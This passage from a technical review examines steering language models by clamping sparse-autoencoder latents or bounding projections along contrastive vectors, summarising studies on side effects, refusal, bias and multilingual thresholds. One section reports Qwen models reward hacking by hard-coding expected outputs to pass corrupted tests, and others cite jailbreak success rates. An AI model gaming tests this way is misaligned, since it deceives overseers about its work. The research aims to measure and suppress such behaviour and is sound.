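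The second problem is that a standard SAE's latents cannot have negative activations. A contrastive vector contains both what the positive examples have more of and what they have less of than the negative examples. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the latents that were active on either set of examples were more active on the negative set. When the vector lowers a latent, the SAE gives that latent an activation of zero, the same value it gives a latent that the vector doesn't affect.

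It can also report a latent unrelated to the trait. Suppose one latent has the direction $(1,\ 0)$ and another has the largely opposite direction $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$. A vector that lowers the first latent by 1 equals $(-1,\ 0)$, and its projection onto the second direction is 0.8. An SAE that can only add directions, not subtract them, would attribute the vector to the second latent. Mayne and colleagues found a real case in which the SAE assigned the vector to a latent that was rarely active on either the positive or the negative examples. Its direction was nearly opposite to that of a latent that was active on the negative examples.

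This undermines conclusions about what the vector means, including any claim that a trait is made up of a particular list of latents. It doesn't make the vector worse for steering, because bounding a projection doesn't use the SAE.

### Better ways to take a vector apart

Mayne and colleagues suggested running the SAE on each example separately and then subtracting the latents' activations. The SAE then receives only normal inputs, and the differences can be negative, but each comparison includes two reconstruction errors.

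Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, compared latent activations on positive and negative examples of five behaviours, including sycophancy, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. With 50 pairs of examples per behaviour, an average of about 112 latents were more active on the positive examples. A language model given the latents' descriptions classified an average of only 7.6 of these as relevant to the behaviour, and 8 of 108 for sycophancy.

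This count suggests that many of the latents are irrelevant, but each irrelevant latent may contribute very little to the vector. The descriptions could also miss a latent's real function, as the polite latent in Gemma 2 shows. The researchers also kept only latents with a positive difference, so they left out the half of the vector that Mayne and colleagues had shown is easy to overlook.

They also repaired the vectors, first by subtracting the irrelevant latents and then by adding relevant ones that the examples had missed. The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviour, across 50 test questions.

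| Vector | Sycophancy | Average of five behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contrastive vector | 20% | 45.6% |
| Irrelevant latents subtracted | 24% | 49.2% |
| Missing latents added | 30% | 52.8% |
| Both | 34% | 56.4% |

Adding what was missing helped about twice as much as removing irrelevant latents. For sycophancy, the irrelevant latents made a difference of only two answers in 50, which could be chance. But this score could easily understate the harm they do, because it measures only whether the behaviour appeared, not what else changed.

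Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) change the SAE itself in *AbsTopK*, keeping the latents whose activations are largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. A single latent can then represent both ends of a contrast; one, for example, is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". They report that steering with such latents matches or beats steering with contrastive vectors in tests on four models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on the same idea and points out that signed latents double a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

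Signed latents would suit traits with two opposite poles, such as warmth and coldness. A standard SAE needs a separate latent for each pole, so clamping the warmth latent to zero leaves the coldness latent free to vary. A signed latent could cover the whole range, as a projection does. It would not solve the first problem Mayne and colleagues identified, because its encoder would still have biases fitted to normal activations.

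Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid both problems by training a small SAE, with only 16 latents, on differences between activations. They match each token from the positive examples with the most similar token from the negative ones and subtract one activation from the other. Differences are therefore the SAE's normal input, and a decrease in something can have its own latent.

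They applied this to a vector for unsafe answers in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its parts included hacking, explosives and disinformation, but also unwanted ones, such as telling the user that the request is illegal. That part may have appeared because the unsafe set contained more requests that invite such a warning.

To test whether the parts of a vector were purer than the whole, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the models on 128 unrelated instructions and measured how similar the resulting changes were. For the vector of unsafe answers and another for medical text, the parts gave more consistent changes on average in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, which was mostly about cyberattacks. The same examples gave a much more mixed vector at layer 20, so how narrow a vector is can evidently depend on the layer. Some of the parts' advantage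 came from discarding unclear parts beforehand, and the parts were mostly topics, not character traits.

### A bundle or a slice

A contrastive vector bundles several behaviors, so capping it can change one that wasn't a problem, while a latent is narrow, so capping it can miss part of the trait. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for praise and the second for agreement with false claims, and a sycophancy vector built from examples of both has the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. A token from an honest but gushing answer might have the activation $(5,\ 0)$, with a projection of 3. Capping the projection at 2 changes the activation to $(4.4,\ -0.8)$. The answer is still gushing, and the edit has reduced agreement, which was not a problem. Capping a latent for praise at 2 would give $(2,\ 0)$, the right result here, but the same cap would do nothing on a token at $(0,\ 5)$, where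 the model is agreeing with something false.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement can vary separately. For sycophancy, a single latent is therefore likely to be too narrow, and a contrastive vector is likely to mix the two behaviors. Neither problem would matter much if praise and agreement always rose and fell together. More varied examples can reduce the accidental content of a contrastive vector, such as a topic that appears only in the positive set, but they cannot separate praise from agreement if the researcher has put both under one label. A latent's narrowness does not depend on the examples, and the remedy is to use more latents.

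The number of latents needed seems to vary with the target. Louapre gained almost nothing from adding more Eiffel Tower latents. For survival-instinct behaviour, Wang, Wu and colleagues had little success with five or fewer latents, began to outperform the plain contrastive vector at 13, and did best with about 15 to 20. The survival-instinct result is probably the better guide to persona traits, because it concerns a disposition that can take many forms.

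Adding 20 latents in fixed proportions, as they did, amounts to adding one vector, so it has the same limits as using a single direction. Clamping or capping each latent at its own level would avoid those limits. In the example, separate caps on praise and agreement would correct both tokens without pushing the other behaviour below zero. However, each latent would need its own target, and absorption could still leave some of the trait outside all of the latents.

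## What else changes when a latent is clamped?

Clamping a latent hard enough to change one behaviour usually changes others. In the most striking example, a clamp that made a small model refuse nearly all harmful requests also cut its score on school mathematics by more than half. The damage rises steeply with clamp strength and can be slight at low settings. Some of the evidence comes from addition instead of clamping, but the two have the same effect on any token where the latent is zero.

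### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects. The researchers took 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology and steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. At each strength, they gave the model two knowledge tests (MMLU and PubMedQA), the BBQ test of nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

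Accuracy on the knowledge tests mostly held up at clamp values between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers. The post cites Templeton and colleagues for the details of the procedure. If it also uses their units, the Golden Gate clamp, at ten times the latent's maximum, was well outside the −5 to 5 range.

Clamping had side effects even when the strength stayed inside the range. Raising the strength from −5 to 5 on a latent that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent about immigration changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points. With ten sampled answers per question,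 the 3.9-point shift could be partly noise, but the 21.6-point shift is less likely to be.

The effect on immigration may come from the training data rather than from a fault in the edit. People who oppose abortion often favour stricter immigration rules too, and a model trained on their writing may well have learned the connection. In a small comparison, Anthropic found that changing the prompt and steering had similar off-target effects on these two subjects. Some side effects may therefore come from what the model associates with a trait, and would occur with any method that changes the trait.

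The favourable cases were a latent for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to lower all nine bias scores. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality latent may have slightly reduced accuracy.

Clamping a separate latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpreted as a neutral position. A model that picked answers at random would also reach 50%, so this figure alone is weak evidence of balance. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show how the steered model would behave in conversation.

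### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues clamped a latent in the strict sense, with the reconstruction error restored. To find a latent for refusal, they recorded which latents were active while Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped candidates to 12 on 250 test questions and kept the latent that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently. The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety before answering. The requests come from the Wild Guard dataset, and GSM8K is the mathematics test.

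| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Unsurprisingly, clamping a refusal latent makes a model refuse some safe requests. The lower benchmark scores are more surprising, because the steered model never refused a benchmark question. On MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other, which could lower its score even if clamping left its factual knowledge intact. But that preference can't explain the even larger drop on GSM8K, whose problems aren't multiple choice.

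Benchmark scores also fell, by similar or greater amounts, when O'Brien and colleagues clamped a latent for Western philosophy instead of one for refusal. With that clamp, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They also repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp at 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

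Lower settings did much less harm. When researchers clamped two refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini to 4, the success rate of jailbreaks that append a string of text optimised to prevent a refusal fell from 53.8% to 13.0%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 3 points, and its GSM8K score rose by 2. A low clamp may have been enough because the model would have refused without the added string, so the clamp only had to restore that tendency. Getting a model to refuse what it would normally answer seems to take a higher setting.

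### Changes of voice

The side effects most relevant to persona control are unintended changes in how a model talks. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied latents that are active when a model denies having thoughts or feelings. They added multiples of each latent's decoder direction at every token.

In Qwen3 1.7B, 87.5% of unsteered answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. A moderate increase in the disclaimer latent lowered this figure to 34.4%, and twice that increase lowered it to zero, although turning the latent up should presumably have raised it. In place of the disclaimers, the answers took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher and discussed "the nature of thought". In Gemma 2 2B, turning a similar latent down cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, but it also raised the share of answers in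 which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. A judge scoring only disclaimers would have recorded a moderate success and missed the switch to "we".

The new voice was fluent in Gemma but mostly not in Qwen, and a standard check missed the problem. The check looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. It flagged none of Qwen's 96 answers at the moderate setting, but only 12 of them were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. This matters for other studies that use coherence to set steering strength. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, steered each persona latent at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. If the judge of coherence is good, such a rule keeps the text readable, but it doesn't limit other side effects.

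When several latents share a trait, a researcher may have to steer them all, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this can cause damage that steering any one of them does not. They picked three Qwen latents, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model equally far in random directions. In Gemma, turning up three latents together ruined 58.3% of answers to unrelated requests, compared with 1.7% for a random push of the same size.

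### Predicting side effects in advance

Duan tested whether easily computed statistics about a latent can predict the side effects of steering it, which would help identify safe latents in advance. The test covered 300 latents in each of four models, with statistics drawn from 2,048 short Wikipedia passages per model. To measure the side effects, Duan added one unit of the latent's decoder direction at the last token of a passage and recorded what changed, using passages where the latent was strongly active and others where it was not.

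One measure, stability, is the consistency of the effect on the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. If $\Delta\ell_k$ is the change in the logits on passage $k$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\!\big(\Delta\ell_k,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big).$$

A latent that pushes the output in the same direction everywhere scores 1. The other measure, collateral spread, counts the latents at a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05. Duan also divides this count by the average size of the change in the logits, so that a latent doesn't appear to have few side effects merely because it has little effect overall.

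The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on latents not used to fit the predictor. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Model | Stability | Later latents disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These predictions are useful but far from exact, and no single statistic worked best in every model. In GPT-2, the best predictor of collateral spread was crowding, or how closely a latent's decoder direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours (a correlation of 0.47). In Llama, it was the size of the latent's direct effect on the logits (0.46). Results were weakest in Gemma, where most of the predictive signal for stability disappeared once Duan controlled for the strength of the effect.

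Duan then used the predictions to choose latents and steered with them on new text. In Llama, the latents that Duan's method ranked as clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents, per unit of effect, than those it ranked as messy (0.209 against 0.281). The clean latents were no more stable, however. Both groups scored about 0.2 on a version of the stability measure that ignores the sign of the cosine, so even the clean latents had quite different effects from one passage to the next. The pushes were also small and affected only one token, so Duan has not yet shown that the method can predict something like the collapse in Phi-3 Mini's mathematics.

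Clamping to zero gives similarly inconsistent effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed latents from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the changes in the logits. Across three SAEs, 10,632 latents related to which country a city is in gave enough data to classify, and only 25 of them moved the output in one consistent direction. Three of the 239 latents involved in tasks such as copying a word from the prompt did the same. The criteria were strict, and more than half of the latents fitted no category, but latents with one reliable effect are evidently rare at this layer.

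Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, propose a diagnostic called contamination. Each latent gets a relevance score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, according to how much more active it is on text about the target topic than on general text. For an output of $T$ tokens and an SAE with $m$ latents,

$$\text{contamination} = \frac{1}{Tm}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z'_{t,i}\,(1 - s_i),$$

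where $z'_{t,i}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$ after steering. A high value means that much of the activity is in latents with little relevance to the topic.

The contamination score identified one case of complete collapse, in which Gemma 2 2B scored 1.03 when steered too hard towards legal language. In Gemma 3 1B, the score was nearly the same when steering had no effect (0.33) as when it worked (0.30). GPT-2 scored 0.002, about 150 times lower than Gemma 3, but this probably has little to do with side effects, because its active latents also have values about 160 times smaller. Contamination is therefore at best a warning sign of collapse, and Joshi and colleagues tested it by steering towards topics, not traits.

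### Why one latent disturbs so much

Overlap between decoder directions is part of the explanation, and the predictive value of crowding in GPT-2 suggests that it matters in practice. But overlap can't explain everything, because the three Gemma latents that did so much damage together were almost exactly at right angles to one another, so they weren't all pushing in the same direction.

The largest losses probably occur mainly because the clamped values are far outside the normal range. In Phi-3 Mini, a clamp at 10 lowered the GSM8K score by 12.5 points, and a clamp at 12 lowered it by 47. If overlap alone were responsible, the disturbance should grow roughly in proportion to the clamp, and the second loss should have been about 15 points. Test scores don't have to fall in proportion to the disturbance, but a drop this steep looks more like a model breaking down. *ScopeSAE* (2026) found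 damage from strong clamps with every type of SAE it tested, and also attributes it to the activation moving so far from anything in training that the model can no longer compute coherently with it.

Clamping strength is hard to keep low. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set latents to values beyond their observed range to get interesting results. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 88 of 100 refusal-related latents in Gemma 2 2B reached the study's threshold for changing behaviour at strengths between 2 and 10, and the other 12 did not reach it within the range tested. If a latent needs more strength than the model can tolerate, no setting will produce the intended change without side effects.

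The effect of changing a model's activations depends on more than the size of the change. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shifted Qwen's activations in random directions, its vocabulary became about a third less varied, but it usually still wrote a recognisable recipe. Suppressing the three latents together changed the activations by about the same amount, but sometimes left the recipe with no content.

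Researchers usually choose a latent by what activates it, which may differ from what it causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents in Gemma 2 separately for each role. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction would most directly promote. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list, and the output score is how much a strong push on the latent raises the probability of the listed tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the strength was so high that the model wrote "school" over and over.

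Dropping latents with low output scores raised the mean *AxBench* result at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2, though prompting scored 1.08. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their latents after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, where a latent is more likely to detect something in the input than to control the output. Using such an early layer may have contributed to their poor results.

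The output score is less helpful for persona traits because it relies on a short list of characteristic tokens, and a trait like flattery has none. Arad and colleagues also found that latents in the middle layers, where OpenAI looked for its persona latents, tended to score low on both measures. The practical alternative is to steer with each candidate latent and score the resulting behaviour, using random latents as a control. The control is necessary because almost any steering can change some traits. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random latent nearly eliminated refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

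Finally, a fixed clamp acts on every token, even where the trait is irrelevant. A word problem about apples contains nothing to refuse, but the clamp in Phi-3 Mini still raised the refusal latent to 10 or 12 on every token of the problem. This worsens the other side effects, because the overlap and the abnormal values then occur throughout the text.

### What a one-sided bound would remove

Replacing the fixed clamp with a cap or a floor on the latent's activation would remove only some of these causes. The table applies to thresholds above zero and within the latent's normal range.

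| Cause of side effects | Cap on the latent | Floor under the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Edits where the trait is irrelevant | Removed | Remains |
| Abnormally high values | Removed | Removed for the latent itself, but its combination with other latents may still be unusual |
| Overlapping decoder directions | Remains, but on far fewer tokens | Remains |
| Gap between what activates a latent and what it causes | Remains | Remains |

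Because latents are sparse, a floor changes far more tokens than a cap. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, a cap changes at most that 1%, since the latent is zero on the rest and already satisfies the cap, while a positive floor changes at least the other 99%. A floor is therefore almost the same edit as a fixed clamp, which fits the finding in *AxBench* that a minimum clamp made no significant difference to steering performance.

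A cap can only weaken a trait, so it suits someone who wants less flattery but not someone who wants more neutrality or more refusals. The benefits in Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini both came from turning a latent up. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a clamp that acts only on tokens where the latent already exceeds a threshold. Such a clamp could strengthen a trait without changing the model's behavior on unrelated text, but only where the trait had already begun to appear. The paper also describes using one latent to trigger a change in a separate refusal latent. That would let a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, provided the trigger latent reliably detects such requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a separate prompt classifier to decide when to clamp, so that the clamp would be off while the model does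 arithmetic.

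## What else changes when a projection is bounded?

Bounding a projection doesn't require an SAE, but it has side effects for two reasons. The direction may encode more than the trait, in which case every edit along it also changes something else. The projection may also cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the edit then changes an answer that was fine. Most of the evidence on what directions encode comes from adding them to activations, which few researchers have compared with bounding. That evidence is still relevant to bounding, because a cap or a floor moves activations along the same line whenever it takes effect.

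### Steering one behaviour changes many others

The widest survey of side effects along contrastive vectors is by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They made vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their own behaviour. The researchers added each of these at five strengths, staying within the range where the text remained fluent, and a judge model scored the answers to 96 prompts for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

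$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \beta_{ijp},$$

where $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of $j$'s score against steering strength on prompt $p$, $P$ is the number of prompts and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. It is the total change in the score from one end of the range to the other.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects must come from what the vectors contain and not just from disturbing the model. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. A vector for initiative, for example, seems to encode a good deal of elaboration as well.

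The similarity between two vectors' directions predicts such side effects poorly. The best similarity measure explained 23% of the variance in the side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not predict which vectors would increase refusals. Some pairs of traits also affected each other in opposite ways. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No similarity measure can predict both results, because the similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering.

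The asymmetry makes sense if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that later layers respond to. Suppose behaviours A and B have the steering vectors $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, which are at right angles, and a change $x$ in the activation changes A's score by $(1,\ -0.5) \cdot x$ and B's score by $(0.5,\ 1) \cdot x$. Adding A's vector then raises B's score by 0.5, while adding B's vector lowers A's score by 0.5. Bounding a direction can therefore still change refusal, or any other behaviour worth protecting, even if the direction is at right angles to that behaviour's steering vector.

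Refusal is the side effect that matters most for safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and removes the vector before the model is used. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest setting for a hallucination vector cut the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%. The model still scored 77.3% for hallucination, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test barely changed. Tests of only the target trait and general ability would have missed the drop in attack success, which was the largest change.

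But part of that change probably restored refusal that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened. The same model fine-tuned on sycophancy data started at an attack success rate of only 20%. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on safety, and the direction of those effects varied by benchmark. Side effects on refusal can be harmful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Non Grata* that adding directions for conscientiousness and agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B comply with more harmful requests, although the effects differed in other models.

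Task scores can fall too. *Persona Matters* added vectors for seven traits while models answered short exam questions, which a judge graded from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 4B, the humour vector lowered the mean grade by 0.42. Steering towards the opposite pole lowered it for all seven traits, even when that pole was "serious" or "factual". Much of the loss in this model probably comes from the size of the push, which a bound could reduce. If only the content of the vectors mattered, one would expect at least some traits to lower grades in one direction and raise them in the other. Qwen3 32B showed no significant loss, but the study used the same multiplier on vectors of different lengths, so the pushes may not have been comparable.

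### Capping reward hacking

Meek and colleagues ran the best direct test of a cap. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. They also used the original, solvable versions of the same tasks to check whether an edit had damaged the model's ability to program.

To find the hacking direction, they took sentences in which the model planned a hack and sentences in which it declined to. They got a direction for each group by comparing its mean activation with that of the rest of the model's reasoning in the same transcript, then subtracted the decline direction from the hack direction. The highest projection onto the result in the tokens before a tool call predicted a hack better than the average projection did. Hacking seems to coincide with short spikes in the projection, which is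 a good reason to try capping it.

They also made a vector from passages in which the model referred to a written set of rules against hacking, and trained other vectors directly to make honest completions more likely and hacks less likely. The table shows some of their results. They made all the edits at layer 35, on the model's reasoning tokens.

| Intervention | Corrupted tasks hacked | Original tasks solved |
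|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 77% |
| Hacking vector, cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Hacking vector, cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Hacking vector, 2 units subtracted | 3% | 72% |
| Hacking vector, 6 units subtracted | 0% | 77% |
| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 73% |
| Rules vector, 8 units added | 3% | 72% |
| Vector optimised for capping, cap at −8 | 2% | 63% |
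| Vector optimised for addition, 16 units added | 0% | 82% |

Capping worked well, with little visible change in programming ability, but adding an optimised vector gave the best combined result. The differences in the last column are uncertain because each figure comes from only 60 runs. The 90% confidence interval for the unedited model's 75% is 65% to 83%, so the 82% may not be a real improvement, and even the drop to 63% could be partly due to chance.

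Along the hacking vector, capping and subtraction gave results that these tests cannot tell apart. A cap should still disturb the model less. If four tokens have projections of 3, 1, 1 and 1, a cap at 2 changes only the first, and the average push is 0.25. Subtracting 1 from every token brings the first to the same value but has an average push of 1. Meek and colleagues compare pushes along different directions with

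$$\text{mean push} = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t|,$$

where $c_t$ is the amount of $v$ added to token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's normal activations. A push counts for more along a direction in which those activations rarely vary. They report that their one-sided edits disturbed the activations less than uniform addition did. This advantage did not show up in the number of problems solved, perhaps because the subtractions were already mild enough to do little harm.

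The hacking vector also partly reflects how close the model is to finishing. When the model declines to hack, it is often about to give up and submit its failing program. Meek and colleagues built a separate vector for being close to the next action, and its cosine similarity with the hacking vector was −0.24, so pushing the model away from hacking also pushes it a little towards finishing. Some of the fall in hacking could come from the model stopping sooner, but if that were the main reason, the model should have solved noticeably fewer of the original tasks than it did.

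A test on short stories gives clearer evidence of entanglement. The researchers asked Qwen to write about characters who would lose something by answering a question honestly, such as whether a stereo was broken before its owner posted it. They added or subtracted the same hacking vector and graded what the character said, using 20 stories for each of six plots at every strength. Without steering, the characters lied in 33% of the stories. Adding 16 units raised this to 56%, and subtracting 16 lowered it to 27%.

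So a direction found in programming transcripts also affects whether a fictional father tells his daughter that he missed her scene in the school play. It may represent trickery in general, since the words most closely associated with it include "trick" and "disguised". But in the plot about an exaggerated résumé, subtracting 16 units *raised* the share of lies from 70% to 90%, though with 20 stories each this could be chance. The story test only added or subtracted along the direction and did not use a cap. A cap would presumably have a smaller effect wherever the story stayed below the threshold, but it would push in the same direction elsewhere.

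### A threshold that fits one domain or language

A threshold is calibrated on particular text, and the projection can shift when the text changes. Meek and colleagues saw this when they moved from programming tasks to questions in ordinary language, where a model could still game the grading. The activations had a different distribution, so they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings. Along the rules vector, they had tried floors of up to 16.5 on the programming tasks, but they reported a floor at 40 for the new questions. That floor lowered hacking from 42% to 30% and raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 7%. Adding 24 units did slightly better, with 27% hacking and 3% broken answers. A floor at 40 adds 40 units to a token that starts at zero, so a one-sided rule with a high threshold can disturb the activations more than addition does.

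The Assistant Axis has the same problem across languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted an axis in each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using translated role prompts and questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference.

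A similarity of 0.378 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. If a floor on the English axis pushed a Swahili activation by 1 unit, 0.378 of a unit would be along the Swahili axis and about 0.93 would be at right angles to it. This example overstates the mismatch for capping, because the similarities are from layer 32, while the published floor acts at layers 46–53, and the axes were more alike in later layers.

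To test the threshold itself, Yoo and colleagues projected the model's mean default activation in each language onto the English axis at layers 46–53. The projections for all 30 other languages fell below the English threshold, and they tended to be lowest for languages with little text on the web. A floor calibrated on English would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30 languages, and it would alter them most in the languages where the model is presumably weakest.

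This conclusion comes from geometry. Yoo and colleagues did not generate any answers with the floor in place, so nobody has measured how the edits would change what speakers of Swahili or Tamil read. The edits might even help, since jailbreaks tend to work better in languages with less training data, and a low projection could mean that the model's assistant character is weaker there. The low projection could equally reflect something harmless about the language's vocabulary or grammar, in which case the floor would distort good answers for no benefit. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring capped and uncapped answers to the same everyday questions in each language.

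The direction seems to transfer across languages better than the threshold does. Yoo and colleagues combined a persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages and steered the model by addition along the axes. The strongest push towards the assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. At most strengths, a language's own axis was not significantly better than the English one at reducing harmful help. Pushing away from the assistant along the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than pushing along the English one. A developer might therefore keep the English direction and calibrate a threshold for each language, although this would require detecting the language and handling conversations that mix several. The test measured only harmful help, so the English axis could still have worse side effects on ordinary writing.

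Even in English, the axis may partly track literary style. Yoo and colleagues examined it with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to write. For the English axis, these were words such as "recommendations" and "assistance" at the assistant end, and Chinese words meaning "eternal", "forever" and "astonishing" at the other. A poem might therefore fall below the floor simply because of its style. Lu and colleagues checked activation capping on four benchmarks, none of which tests imaginative writing, so they could have missed any harm to it.

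### What the one-sided rule contributes

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) applied different rules along the same direction, which separates the effect of the rule from that of the direction. They used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their own failures or be dismissive of distressed users, then tried to restore honesty and compassion. They took each direction from a classifier trained on good and bad answers, and these directions closely matched the usual contrastive vectors. They also used the classifier's decision boundary to set the threshold.

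They compared uniform addition with two one-sided rules that change a token's projection only when it is below the threshold. One rule moves the projection to a fixed target well inside the good range. The other reflects it across the threshold, so that it ends up as far above as it had been below. Both differ from the floor used in activation capping, which raises the projection only as far as the threshold. The table shows the resulting projections for a threshold of 2, a target of 5 and an added amount of 4.

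| Rule | Token at 3 | Token at 1.9 | Token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 | 5.9 | 3 |
| Move to target | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reflection | 3 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Floor | 3 | 2 | 2 |

All three tested rules largely restored both traits. At the settings chosen for each, addition lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, and reflection preserved those scores best. Addition also made the model repeat itself more, and its answers became less coherent in ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. They stayed coherent under the two one-sided rules.

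Moving tokens to the target lowered Llama's general ability when the trait was honesty, but not when it was compassion. Herbster and colleagues traced this loss to neutral text, such as knowledge-test questions, whose projections lay near or below the honesty threshold. The rule pushed many tokens in a chemistry question all the way to the target, even though the question gave the model no reason to be dishonest. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so neutral text did not influence the threshold.

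Reflection did less damage because it barely moves a token that is just below the line. A floor would move such a token half as far, 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the table, so it should do even less damage. But it would also move a token far below the line less than reflection does, and Herbster and colleagues did not test whether this smaller move would be enough to restore honesty.

One-sidedness also matters because it lets the projection vary on the permitted side. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) compared addition with a fixed clamp along a direction for reasoning that leaks into a model's answers when its thinking mode is off. The fixed clamp caused more degenerate repetition at the same dose. The paper attributes this to the loss of normal variation from token to token, although addition also made the model more repetitive than it was without steering.

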